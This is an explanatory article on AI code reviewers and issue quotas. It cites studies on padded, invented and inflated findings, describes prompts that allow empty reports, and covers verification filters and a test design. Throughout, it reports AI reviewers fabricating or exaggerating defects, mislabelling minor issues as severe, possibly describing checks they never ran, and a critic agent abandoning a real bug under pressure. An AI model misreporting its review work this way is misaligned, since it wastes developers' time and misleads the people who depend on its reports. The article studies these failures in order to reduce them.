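The evidence on lost trust is mixed. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said early versions of a review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it. In the survey, though, only 4% said they mostly ignored AI comments, and 89% said they had checked whether the comments were valid. At this company, noise seems to have wasted people's time more than it made them stop reading. These are self-reports, and developers may overstate how carefully they check.

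*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments that three AI reviewers made in 341 open-source projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code, so these figures may overstate how many comments were useful.

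Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, about 93% received no reply. Cynthia and colleagues examined 470 that did. In 112 cases, developers said that the code was as they wanted it, and in 67 they said that the suggestion was wrong. In another 114, they had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. Developers who didn't reply may have distrusted the comment, lacked time or agreed with it.

False reports led the curl project to stop paying people who found security flaws. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, AI-generated submissions drove the share of reports that developers could confirm below 5%, and the project ended the payments on February 1, 2026. This also removed a reward for people with real findings.

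The quality of the reports soon recovered. In Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), the confirmed share was back to about 15% or 16%, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By November, invented reports had almost disappeared. The developers were still overloaded, now mostly by accurate findings that were less serious than the reporters believed.

Anthropic's 45 reports followed this pattern. The developers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was the backwards one. The findings were so minor that Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if this continued. But an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, a memory error that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer.

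## Instructions that let a reviewer report nothing

Changing the instruction is the least wasteful way to stop padding, because a false objection that a reviewer never writes takes up nobody's time and can't mislead a fixer. Developers have tried several wordings in place of a quota. All of them let a reviewer with no real findings return an empty report, but each has a weakness.

Permission to give fewer answers, or none, helped some of the models in experiments by Usman and by Barali and Paudel. But it isn't always enough. In Jin and Chen's tests, GPT-4o rejected most of the correct HumanEval programs under a prompt that let it approve them in one word.

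### An explicit empty report

The simplest wording tells the reviewer what to write when it finds nothing. PhotoStructure tells it to write "No issues found" if thorough research finds no real issues, and adds, "Do not pad the list."

Other lines in the same prompt can undo the permission to report nothing. PhotoStructure bans remarks about style and naming, but later asks the reviewer to suggest removing code comments that only restate a function's name. A reviewer that has found no bugs can still fill its report with these suggestions.

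OpenAI takes a slightly different approach in its coding agent, Codex. Tech Dev Notes' *prompts/gpt_5_codex_prompt.md*, a copy of one of the agent's prompts, tells a model that has found nothing to say so explicitly and to mention "any residual risks or testing gaps". The reader learns something about the limits of the review. But almost every change has some testing gap, so the request also gives the model another way to pad its review. The padding does little harm if it stays out of the list of findings, though an agent that reads the whole reply might act on it anyway.

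A fixed sentence is easy for software to recognize. The sample prompt in *AI Code Review* (2026) requires "No qualifying findings. Patch appears correct under the reviewed scope." The second sentence is too strong, because the same prompt instructs the reviewer to drop findings with confidence below 0.75, or to raise them as questions if they are important. A reviewer that is 70% sure of a bug could therefore leave it out and write that the patch appears correct. "No defects found in the files listed" would be more accurate.

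### An empty list that software accepts

Automated workflows usually need findings in a fixed format, and that format has to allow an empty list. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025) includes a schema that requires a list of findings but sets no minimum length. When the list is empty, the accompanying script posts no comments on individual lines and finishes normally. The loop in Gao and colleagues' experiment had no such handling for an empty list.

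The schema also requires a verdict of "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", an explanation, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. These fields let the reviewer comment on sound code. The script posts them even when there are no findings, so a reader can tell a clean review from one that produced no output. The schema doesn't require the verdict to match the list of findings, so a reviewer could return "patch is incorrect" and list no defects. A reviewer can't withhold a verdict, but it can express doubt through a low confidence score.

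Software can mistake a failed review for a clean one. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the company's review service, explains that every completed review ends with a "neutral" status, whatever it found. A review that crashes or runs out of time gets the same status and shows no findings. A team that merged every change with no review comments would merge some whose reviews had failed. It would be safer to read the machine-readable counts of findings that the service publishes for each severity level and require an explicit zero.

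### A definition instead of a number

Instead of setting a number of issues to report, a prompt can define which issues deserve reporting. The sample prompt in *AI Code Review* sets six conditions for this, including that the change introduced the problem and that the author would probably fix it. The page describes OpenAI's review instructions for Codex as similarly strict, ruling out speculation and faults that existed before the change.

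Both prompts also tell the reviewer not to stop at the first problem, which asks for thoroughness without implying that a second problem exists. *Code Review*, a comparison of coding agents, quotes the short requests in the source code that start a Codex review. These requests ask for "prioritized" findings and don't specify how many.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give OpenAI's reasoning for leaving weak findings out. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is correct, *s* the cost it saves if it is, *t* the cost of checking it, and *f* the further damage from a false alarm. The expected benefit of reporting it is

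*ps* − *t* − (1 − *p*)*f*

This is positive when *p* is greater than (*t* + *f*)/(*s* + *f*). Suppose a finding takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. If catching a certain bug saves an hour, the reviewer should report it whenever the chance of being right exceeds 15/70, or about 21%. If fixing an unclear variable name saves only 4 minutes, the threshold is 15/14, which is more than 1, so the remark isn't worth making even when it is certainly correct.

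When no candidate finding passes its threshold, the best report is an empty one, and every finding that a quota adds makes the review worse. Nobody knows precisely how much harm a false objection or a missed problem does. Trębacz and colleagues call their own balance between the two an "opinionated guess" and let teams change it.

The main weakness of a definition is that the reviewer has to apply it. A reviewer told to report only serious problems can call a minor one serious, and users sometimes have a reason to encourage this. On GitHub, Codex flags only P0 and P1 problems, its two highest priority levels. For teams that want it to flag spelling mistakes in documentation, OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* suggests the instruction "Treat typos in docs as P1." The P1 label then no longer distinguishes a typo from an urgent bug.

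Definitions can also be too broad. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, reports that broad instructions easily created noise in OpenAI's tests. A few narrow rules worked better, especially when they described a safe way to make the change. One rule, for example, protects the names of certain messages that another OpenAI product relies on. It lets a developer keep the old name or add a new message that works alongside the old one. A reviewer given this rule can recognize an acceptable change and report nothing.

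With such rules, the reviewer found 98% of the violations it was supposed to find, compared with 58.3% for a control. Some of that gap is unsurprising if the control had not seen the rules, since many of them record local knowledge that isn't in the code. Still, the developers raised recall by giving the reviewer information, without demanding more findings. They also tested whether the reviewer left clean changes alone, but Srikanth doesn't report how often it did.

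### Qodo's switch to major problems

Qodo, which sells an automated reviewer, redefined what its model should report and, in the same change, allowed it to report nothing. According to Qodo's *Effective AI code suggestions*, the old prompt allowed up to five suggestions per review and prioritized bugs and security holes over style improvements. The model kept suggesting style improvements, which are easier to spot, and sometimes classed them as major concerns. Telling it not to suggest documentation improvements made no difference, and importance scores were too inaccurate to separate serious problems from the rest.

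The new prompt asked only for suggestions that "address major problems and bugs" and told the model to return an empty list if it had none. The rate at which developers accepted suggestions rose by 50%, and the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) in which they applied at least one rose by 11%. These figures come from the vendor, Qodo, which published neither the original rates nor the number of pull requests.

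The 50% rise in the acceptance rate could have happened even if developers applied fewer suggestions. If they had accepted 20 of 100 suggestions before and 15 of 50 after, the rate would have risen from 20% to 30%, which is a 50% rise. The 11% rise in the share of pull requests with an applied suggestion is more persuasive, because removing style suggestions can't by itself increase that share. Either the model found more problems worth fixing, or developers paid more attention to shorter lists.

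Qodo narrowed the scope and allowed an empty list at the same time, so the figures don't separate the effects of the two changes. The old prompt had a cap but no minimum, so the result doesn't measure the effect of removing a quota. It does suggest that a cap alone won't keep out trivial findings if the reviewer is still told to report them.

### Caps on minor comments

Anthropic advises teams to cap only minor comments, which it calls nits. Its example instruction limits the reviewer to five nits per review, with a count of any others in the summary. If the reviewer finds only nits, the summary should begin with "No blocking issues."

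Exempting serious bugs from the cap is sensible, because a cap on all findings hides real defects in bad code. In the earlier example, the reviewer found an average of three real defects per file in the bad code. A cap of three findings per file would make it omit an average of 0.67 real defects per file. In the good code, it would omit fewer than one real defect per 3,000 files.

A reviewer given a cap may treat it as a target, as many of Yang's models did with a stated number of errors. Barali and Paudel's results are reassuring, because stating a maximum barely affected how often their models listed too much. But their task was extraction, and a reviewer allowed up to five nits may behave differently.

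The count of omitted nits is also hard to trust, since nobody sees them. Qodo avoids this by showing some of the findings and keeping the rest behind a "View all" link. This spares a human from reading the complete list but wouldn't protect an agent that receives all of it.

For repeated reviews, Anthropic suggests suppressing new nits after the first round, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach "round seven on style alone". This addresses the padding in later rounds, but it depends on honest severity labels, because a reviewer could get around it by labeling a nit as important. Anthropic's example therefore defines an important finding as one that would break behavior, leak data or prevent the team from undoing a release, and it classes suggestions about style, naming and restructuring as nits "at most".

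### An account of the checking

People who set quotas often want evidence that the reviewer worked hard. The reviewer can provide it by reporting what it checked, whether or not it found anything. The sample prompt in *AI Code Review* has the reviewer write a "Review scope" section that names the version it compared, the changed files it reviewed and any other material it read. Software can check this list against the files in the change and a log of the files the reviewer opened.

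*Security Finding Discovery*, a set of instructions for security reviews with Codex, uses a more detailed record called a coverage ledger. The reviewer lists places where a flaw might be and closes each entry as reportable, suppressed, not applicable or deferred. For one group of functions, the instructions require "mandatory discovery rows first, not automatic reportable findings". The reviewer must examine every function in the group but may conclude that none has a flaw. If it has no plausible candidates at the end, it returns a no-findings result.

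Several other lines in these instructions make it harder to dismiss a candidate. For example, the reviewer may not drop a serious candidate just because the affected feature is out of date. These lines are reasonable when a separate validation step follows, but a team that copied them into a single-step review would probably get more false alarms.

A model can describe checks it never made, so someone should compare at least part of its account of the checking with the log. A model can also read a file without understanding it. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) notes that complete coverage means only that the tools scanned the files, and some kinds of flaw may remain unchecked. The model that overlooked the security hole in Kodus's experiment could truthfully have listed the file containing it as reviewed.

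### How often deployed reviewers stay silent

Three companies have published figures on how often their reviewers report nothing. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives Anthropic's figures, which come from its own engineers' work. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* covers Copilot, and Trębacz and colleagues give a figure for changes that Codex wrote without human help.

| Reviewer | Changes | Reviews with findings | Reviews without findings | Average number of findings |
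|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Code Review | Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 16% | 7.5 |
| Anthropic's Code Review | Under 50 lines | 31% | 69% | 0.5 |
| GitHub's Copilot | All sizes | 71% | 29% | 5.1 |
| OpenAI's Codex | Written entirely by Codex | 36% | 64% | Unpublished |

A quota would fit small changes badly. Anthropic's reviewer reports about 50 findings per hundred small changes. A minimum of three per change would require at least 300, about six times as many. The minimum of ten in BMAD's general-purpose reviewer is higher than Anthropic's average even for changes of more than 1,000 lines.

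The rates aren't directly comparable, because the companies reviewed different code and may count findings differently. They also don't show how many of the reviews that reported nothing missed a defect. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. That figure probably understates the error rate, since an engineer can ignore a false finding without marking it.

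A reviewer that is allowed to report nothing can still be useful. After Anthropic adopted its review system, which sets no quota, the share of pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted as substantive, but a rise that large weakens the claim that only a quota can prevent empty approvals.

### Permission and suggestion

People who write quotas reasonably object that a reviewer allowed to find nothing may not look. Permission to report nothing makes it easy to approve a change without reasoning first. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes did this, and several of the changes it approved that way were wrong.

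Stricter wording can also make a reviewer miss real problems even when it does look for them. Trębacz and colleagues could make their reviewer report a few certain findings or many doubtful ones by changing its guidelines, and they chose to accept somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. A team working on encryption or payments might reasonably accept more false alarms to catch more problems. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. Anthropic advises teams to require a person's approval for every change, whatever the reviewer finds, so that nothing is merged solely because of a careless empty report.

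The wording can also reduce the risk if it permits an empty report without suggesting one. "If you find no defects, return an empty list" only describes what to do after the search. "This change looks fine, but report any defects you find" also permits either answer, but it tells the reviewer to expect no defects. Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, found that describing code as bug-free lowered four older models' detection of vulnerable code by 16 to 93 percentage points, although many of their original detections had named the wrong flaw.

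Earlier conclusions can similarly sway a reviewer in either direction. This is one reason OpenAI gives for not starting its security reviewer from another tool's results, which could shift the reviewer from investigating a problem to confirming or dismissing it. Likewise, a prompt can include a fact such as "all 23 tests pass" without adding that the code is therefore probably sound. The fact alone may still sway the reviewer somewhat, but it is also useful.

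Some instructions fall between permitting an empty review and suggesting one. The sample prompt in *AI Code Review* includes the line "False positives are worse than silence." This makes no claim about the code, but it tells the reviewer to risk missing a real problem rather than report a false one. By Trębacz and colleagues' formula, whether that preference is right depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It suits comments on variable names much better than reports of possible holes in a login system.

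### A quota instruction, rewritten

The quota instruction in this table is made up, but its lines resemble those in real prompts. No published experiment appears to have tested a complete rewrite like this, so the reasons are based on the separate pieces of evidence above.

| Original line | New line | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a cynical reviewer. A careless developer wrote this code." | "Review this change. It may contain several defects or none." | The original encourages the model to expect faults, which raised false alarms in Liang and colleagues' experiment. The new line favors neither result. |
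| "Find at least three issues." | "Report every defect that could give users wrong results, lose data, expose private information or break another part of the program." | A definition replaces the number. The word "every" discourages the reviewer from stopping early. |
| "Include problems with style and naming." | "List up to three minor remarks separately, and give only the number of any others." | Minor remarks can no longer pass as defects, and a fixer can ignore them. |
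| "Label each issue medium, high or critical." | "Label each defect by its consequence. If you cannot determine the consequence, write 'unknown'." | The original has no label for a trivial problem. The new line also removes the need to assume the worst. |
| "If you have fewer than three issues, look harder." | "List the files you read, the inputs you ran and anything you could not check." | The team gets evidence of effort that it can compare with the log, and the reviewer doesn't need another finding to provide it. |
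| "Never answer 'looks good'." | "If you find no defects, return an empty defect list and write 'No defects found in the checks listed'. Do not add findings to fill the list." | The reviewer gets an honest way to finish, and its answer claims no more than it checked. |

The team also has to remove any code that rejects short lists.

With the new instruction, a reviewer of the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit function could return an empty defect list and one minor remark that the function accepts temperatures below absolute zero. It could describe its checks by writing that it had read the function and the weather page that calls it, and that inputs of 0, 100 and −40 had given 32, 212 and −40. It could add that it had no access to the sensor's software.

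## Checking each finding before it counts

The other remedy is to let the first reviewer report too much, then test every finding before anyone acts on it. A checker, either another model or a script, restates each finding as a falsifiable claim, locates the relevant lines, and tries to reproduce the failure. It then keeps the finding or dismisses it with a written reason.

The three objections to the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit function have to be checked differently. If the division drops the fraction, as one objection claims, an input of 37 should return 98 instead of 98.6. The checker runs the function, gets 98.6 and dismisses the finding. The complaint that 9, 5 and 32 have no names doesn't predict a failure, so there is nothing to reproduce. The function does accept temperatures below absolute zero, and running it only confirms this. To dismiss that objection, the checker has to show that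 no such temperature can reach the function. A test run can refute an invented finding, but for an inflated one the checker must also judge whether it matters.

This remedy assumes that a model can judge one specific claim better than a whole piece of work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on mathematical proofs. One part of the system proposes as many errors as it can, and another labels each one as not real, minor or substantial. On research-level problems, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b ranked a valid solution above an invalid one 68% of the time. When it judged single proposed errors, it ranked a substantial one above a harmless one 90% of the time. These are different tasks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

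The results for complete solutions show the same pattern. When Nie and colleagues allowed the system to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, it caught 58.0% of the invalid ones. Voting sixteen times on the whole solution caught 35.9%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each method's cutoff on the same problems they used to score it.

### Running the reviewer's own repair

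When a reviewer proposes a repair, the checker can run it. Jin and Chen used this in their Fix-guided Verification Filter, which starts when a reviewer rejects a program and supplies a corrected version.

1. The filter takes the tests that come with the programming task and has GPT-4o write more from the task description.
2. It runs the original program and the repaired one on these tests.
3. If both pass and return the same outputs, the repair was unnecessary, and the filter overturns the rejection.
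4. If the original passes and the repair fails, the repair broke working code, and the filter overturns the rejection.
5. If the original fails and the repair passes, the rejection stands.
6. If both fail, the filter falls back on the task's own tests, shows the reviewer which tests failed and asks again, at most twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

The table shows the results on HumanEval with the longest of Jin and Chen's prompts.

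| Model | Correct code rejected, before | Correct code rejected, after | Buggy code accepted, before | Buggy code accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 23.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% | 8.7% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% | 27.4% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small | 50.0% | 16.5% | 3.7% | 5.5% |

The average false alarm rate across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Most models also accepted slightly more buggy code, because a few buggy programs passed the tests. Gemini accepted slightly less. The filter cannot have caused this, since it only overturns rejections, so the figures from before and after may come from separate runs.

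This is close to a best case because the filter had the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs should pass by design. A script that ran only those tests and ignored the reviewer would have rejected almost no correct code. The remaining false alarms probably came from incorrect tests written by GPT-4o or from reviews without a usable repair, though Jin and Chen don't break them down by cause. A team reviewing new code seldom has a complete set of tests, so it would depend more on tests written by a model.

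Those tests also determine whether inflated findings survive. If the reviewer repairs the temperature function by naming its constants, both versions behave identically and the filter dismisses the objection. If the repair raises an error below absolute zero, the finding survives if GPT-4o writes a test that expects an error at −300, because the original fails that test and the repair passes it. Jin and Chen tried to prevent this by restricting the extra tests to what the description requires.

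### What a filter does to a padded list

Suppose a list contains *R* real findings and *F* false ones, and a filter keeps a real finding with probability *a* and a false one with probability *b*. Over many such lists, the precision after filtering is

*aR* / (*aR* + *bF*)

If each rejection counts as one finding, Jin and Chen's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval give rough values for *a* and *b*. Claude's rejection rate for correct programs fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, so about 19% of its false rejections survived. Its rejection rate for buggy programs fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%, so about 99% of its true rejections survived.

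The table applies these rates and two made-up filters to lists of three findings. The last column uses the earlier example of good code under a quota of three, where each file averages 0.3 real findings and 2.7 padded ones.

| Filter | Real findings kept | False findings kept | Precision with 2 real, 1 false | Precision with 1 real, 2 false | Precision on good code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 10% |
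| Claude's rates | 99% | 19% | 91% | 72% | 37% |
| Lenient | 90% | 50% | 78% | 47% | 17% |
| Harsh | 60% | 5% | 96% | 86% | 57% |

Filtering works well when the list contains real findings. On good code, a filter with Claude's rates still leaves a list that is mostly false. For 90% of the remaining findings on good code to be real, a filter would have to dismiss at least 80 of every 81 false findings, even if it kept every real one.

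Longer lists also give the filter more chances to make a mistake. If a correct file receives three padded findings and each has a 19% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 47%. That assumes the filter's mistakes are independent. A gate that blocks on any surviving finding would then stop almost half of the correct files.

Still, a good filter can greatly reduce the false findings that come with a quota. In the earlier example, a quota that raised recall from 0.6 to 0.9 on good code added 17 false findings for each extra defect. A filter with Claude's rates cuts that to about three. The harsh filter removes nearly all the padding but leaves only 0.27 real findings per file, fewer than the 0.30 from an ordinary review with no quota or filter.

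### From BMAD's minimum to its triage

BMAD's code review once sent reviewers back if they reported fewer than three findings. In the current version, described in BMad Method's *Review a Change*, up to four reviewers read the same change separately. A triage step then checks each finding individually, reading the code at the location cited in the finding and far enough beyond the changed lines to tell whether the claimed consequence occurs. It bases the severity label on that verified consequence.

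The triage dismisses findings that are noise, refuted or unsubstantiated, and must record a reason for each dismissal. It sorts the rest into clear fixes, real problems that the change didn't cause, and choices only the user can make.

The old rule required a minimum number of findings, while the triage checks whether each one is right. A reviewer with one real finding would have failed the old rule but can now finish. The change is close to what alexeyv proposed after the complaint about sprint-status.yaml. A user who disagrees with the triage can see what it dismissed and why.

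BMAD's developers once treated a series of short lists of findings as a warning sign, but they now tell users to stop reviewing when the findings are mostly low-value notes about exotic cases. If a third round still turns up serious problems, they suspect the specification is weak or contradictory and advise fixing it instead of running another review.

The triage step reads the code, but its published description doesn't require it to run anything, so a plausible but false argument could get past it. The developers have published no figures on how many findings it dismisses or how often it is right.

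BMAD's newer general review instructions no longer set a minimum number of findings. Tessl's copy of them, *bmad-review*, tells reviewers to "never pad to look thorough" and accepts an empty list. But the adversarial reviewer still treats an empty result as suspicious, which is a weaker form of minimum, and each reviewer also loads its own instruction file, which could still set a number. The general instructions include no triage step, so the user receives the findings unchecked. Copies of the earlier reviewer, such as the one in the online directory SkillsMP, still contain the old minimum of ten.

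### Reviewers told to kill findings

A checker can also be told to refute a finding instead of judging it neutrally. In *Refute-or-Promote* (April 2026), Abhinav Agarwal describes using such checkers in a 31-day search for flaws in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard.

Each suspected security flaw went through up to four stages. In the first, one agent argued that the flaw was real while two others tried to disprove it. The opponents saw only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning could not sway them. The second stage had two advocates and three opponents. The third required a practical test. In the fourth, a model from a different family gave its own critique.

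About 36 of roughly 171 suspected flaws (21%) survived both stages. The first stage removed about 63% of the suspected flaws, and the second removed about 42% of the rest. Agarwal worked out these figures afterward because the procedure changed during the search. In the two projects that used the final procedure, 5 of 30 suspected flaws survived. Across the whole search, four of the surviving flaws received entries in the CVE list, the public catalog of security flaws.

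These rates measure how harsh the process was but not how accurate, because Agarwal did not check how many of the discarded flaws were real. At least one was real. Agents had unanimously decided not to report a flaw in lcms2, a color-management library, because they thought an attacker would need a file of at least 174 MB. Agarwal overrode them, and an agent with a different task found that a 4.8 KB file was enough. The flaw is now in the CVE list.

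The false report of an OpenSSL vulnerability is the opposite mistake. The supposed flaw was a padding oracle, in which an attacker sends altered versions of an encrypted message and learns a little about its content from how the software responds to each. Agarwal says more than 80 agents endorsed it, but only ten seem to have had the job of reviewing it.

The agents had assumed that valid padding meant the software had recovered the correct key, which is true of the original message. An altered message with valid padding produces a wrong key, and decryption then fails the same way it does with invalid padding, so the attacker learns nothing. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three cases. Both cases with a wrong key returned identical values, which refuted the finding.

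The ten agents' agreement was weak evidence because they shared a mistaken assumption. Using a different model can help. In Agarwal's search of the file-system library libfuse, a model from another family found errors in 3 of 19 repairs that the first family had approved. But two families can also share a mistake, so their agreement isn't proof either.

A test that reproduces a failure can still mislead, so before trusting it, the checker should confirm that the failure comes from the program under review. In the search of wolfSSL, an encryption library, one demonstration appeared to confirm a leak, but it had detected a value that it had computed itself.

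### A critic that audits the reviewer

In the *Adversarial Review* method, which Qiu and Gill presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, the reviewer and its critic exchange messages while the code stays fixed. The main agent edits the code only after that exchange ends. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers compared this with simpler arrangements and with MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their verdicts. One test used the programming puzzles mentioned earlier. Another used 100 real code changes and measured how well the comments matched those of human reviewers, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

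| Method | Agents | Puzzles solved (of 105) | Hard puzzles solved (of 57) | Match with human reviews (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1 | 77% | 35 | Not applicable |
| Self-criticism | 1 | 77% | 35 | Not applicable |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 | 0.495 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 | 0.503 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 | 0.501 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 | 0.457 |
| Adversarial Review with an evidence rule | 3 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.533 |

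Adding a critic helped with the puzzles, but adding a second reviewer did not. On the real code changes, the critic made the reviews worse than those of a single reviewer. If its instructions there resembled the ones for the puzzles, they help explain why. The puzzle instructions told the critic both to reject false findings and to name bugs the reviewer had missed, so it could add findings, as it did in the case described earlier, as well as remove them.

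In another case, the critic pointed out a real bug that the reviewer had missed. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the bug disappeared from the review. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus.

The researchers then required the critic to agree with the finding, disagree and cite code that contradicts it, or raise a concern without citing code. If the critic raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that either confirmed or refuted the bug. This gave the best score, 0.533. But they wrote the rule after studying failures on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other code. A correct comment also lowers the score if no human reviewer made it.

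On 500 real issues in Python projects, the original method solved 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for a single agent, but it used about 4.5 times as many tokens (units of text) as the single agent. It also caused some failures. In one, the task was to add an option for writing tables to the astronomy library Astropy. The reviewer raised the case of a user calling the reading function separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the issue. The main agent changed the code to handle that case and failed the tests, while the single agent's smaller change passed. A critic needs to check whether a finding is in scope as well as whether it is true.

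### Written reviews with nothing to run

A checker can compare a comment on a research paper with the paper's text, though no test run can settle whether the comment is right. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits this job between two models. A language model rewrites the comment as one to six explicit statements without seeing the paper. A cheaper model, which returns probabilities instead of text, then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The comment's score is the lowest of these probabilities.

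In one example, a reviewer objected that the experiments were hard to reproduce because they used only Gopher, a model that was not publicly available. The paper had an appendix with results from a public model, so the claim that it tested only Gopher was false.

Song and colleagues tested PremiseCheck on 9,267 comments about 217 papers, with labels based on experts' judgments. In its most accurate setting, it performed about as well as GPT-5.5 reading the whole paper for each comment, at about half the cost, but neither was very accurate. Given one comment with a factual error and one without, PremiseCheck scored the one with the error lower 63% to 69% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing.

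That is too weak to justify dismissing comments automatically. In reviews of language-processing papers, 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. Among the 5% of comments that PremiseCheck found most suspicious, roughly 10 to 14% did, two to three times the overall rate. A system that deleted those comments would mostly delete correct ones. Song and colleagues instead propose showing a person the flagged comment and the statement that the paper appears to refute.

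The rewriting step can also introduce errors. In a sample of false alarms from the language-processing reviews, Song and colleagues attributed 58% to rewritten statements that added to, redirected or blurred what the reviewer said. A checker of code reviews could make the same mistake when it restates a vague finding as a testable claim, so it should keep the original wording beside the new one.

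PremiseCheck also does not catch inflated findings, because it does not judge importance. "The paper tests only three datasets" may be true and still not matter. When Song and colleagues also counted unimportant concerns and unreasonable requests as errors, PremiseCheck did worse than GPT-5.5.

### Who has to prove the point

A team can't confirm or refute some findings with the available evidence, so it has to decide in advance how to handle them. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured how much this choice matters when a reviewer can replace another agent's decision. In each task, the agent had to choose, from seven options, the best one that satisfied a fixed rule. Ali tested two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

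When the reviewer could change anything, both models replaced the best option with a worse one in 85 of 96 tasks. Ali then allowed a change only if software verified the reviewer's evidence that the original choice broke the rule and the new one did not. With this check, none of the 96 correct choices changed.

The strict rule also blocked useful changes. In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, some original choices were allowed but not the best. The reviewers could often improve them, but the rule forbade it. In those cases, the rule lowered the share of best outcomes by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 88 for Mistral. Similarly, requiring a failing test for every code-review finding would probably protect sound code from invented objections but also discard real problems that are hard to reproduce, such as bugs that depend on the exact timing of two events.

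The opposite rule keeps every finding until the checker refutes it, so a checker that tends to agree may accept them all. Axiomantic's *adversarial-review*, a set of instructions for agents that recheck work against review comments, imposes a "disagreement quota" when the agent agrees with every comment. This recreates the original problem in the checking step. If all the comments are correct, the agent can meet the quota only by inventing an objection to one of them, and a real defect may be dismissed as a result.

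A third option is to pass unresolved findings to a person. In a further test, Ali let the reviewers keep the original choice, replace it or escalate it as something they couldn't verify. Qwen kept all 48 correct choices, while Mistral replaced all 48. Neither model escalated any of its choices in 288 reviews. Stronger models may escalate more often, but a team that relies on this option should test whether its own checker ever uses it.

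## How to test whether an instruction makes a reviewer invent problems

A team could test issue quotas on its own reviewer. It would need about 100 pieces of work that it believes to be correct, a copy of each with one known defect, and people to judge what the reviewer reports. The test's 1,200 reviews would cost around $50 at the prices in Shen and colleagues' Django study, and the people would cost far more.

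### Items in pairs

The correct items should resemble the team's everyday work, such as short functions that pass their tests and have caused no trouble in months of use. A developer copies each one and inserts a single defect into the copy. For example, the developer could change 32 to 30 in a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit function, so an input of 100 returns 210 instead of 212. A test that passes on the original and fails on the copy confirms the defect is real.

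The developer also records each defect's location, its consequence and an input that exposes it. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which presents a benchmark of multi-round reviews, describes similar "defect cards" that list a description, location, category and severity level.

Pairing two versions of a function that differ by one character also keeps the reviewer from using size to guess which code is bad. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had to select 500 clean code changes similar in size to its 500 flawed ones to remove that clue.

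The defects should vary in difficulty. If the reviewer finds them all without a quota, the test can't show whether a quota raises recall. Two side studies in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), on farm prices and recessions, had this problem because every reviewer got every answer right. A trial run on 20 items should reveal whether the defects are too easy.

### Six instructions

The team reviews every item under six instructions that differ only in the count rule.

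| Count rule | Line in the prompt | Can the reviewer obey it on correct work without padding? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | Yes |
| At least one | "Report at least one problem." | No |
| At least three | "Report at least three problems." | No |
| Exactly three | "Report exactly three problems." | No |
| At most three | "Report at most three problems." | Yes |
| Explicit empty report | "If you find no problems, return an empty list." | Yes |

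The rest of the prompt stays the same, including the severity definitions and an output format that accepts a list of any length. Comparing "at least three" with "at most three" shows whether padding comes from the minimum or from the mention of three. A comparison between a prompt that explicitly allows an empty report and one with no rule about the number of issues shows whether stating the permission helps when the reviewer could already report nothing.

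A prompt borrowed from a benchmark may already include a target number of issues. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) told eight models to report only problems they could trace to a specific line, but also to aim for four to six per code change. Depending on the model, an average of 19% to 42% of comments were fabricated. Kumar didn't test the prompt without the target, and human reviewers had commented on every change in the set, so we can't tell from these figures how much the target contributed to the fabrication.

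Each review should start in a new conversation. Running an item's six reviews close together, in random order, keeps a change in the model from affecting one rule more than another.

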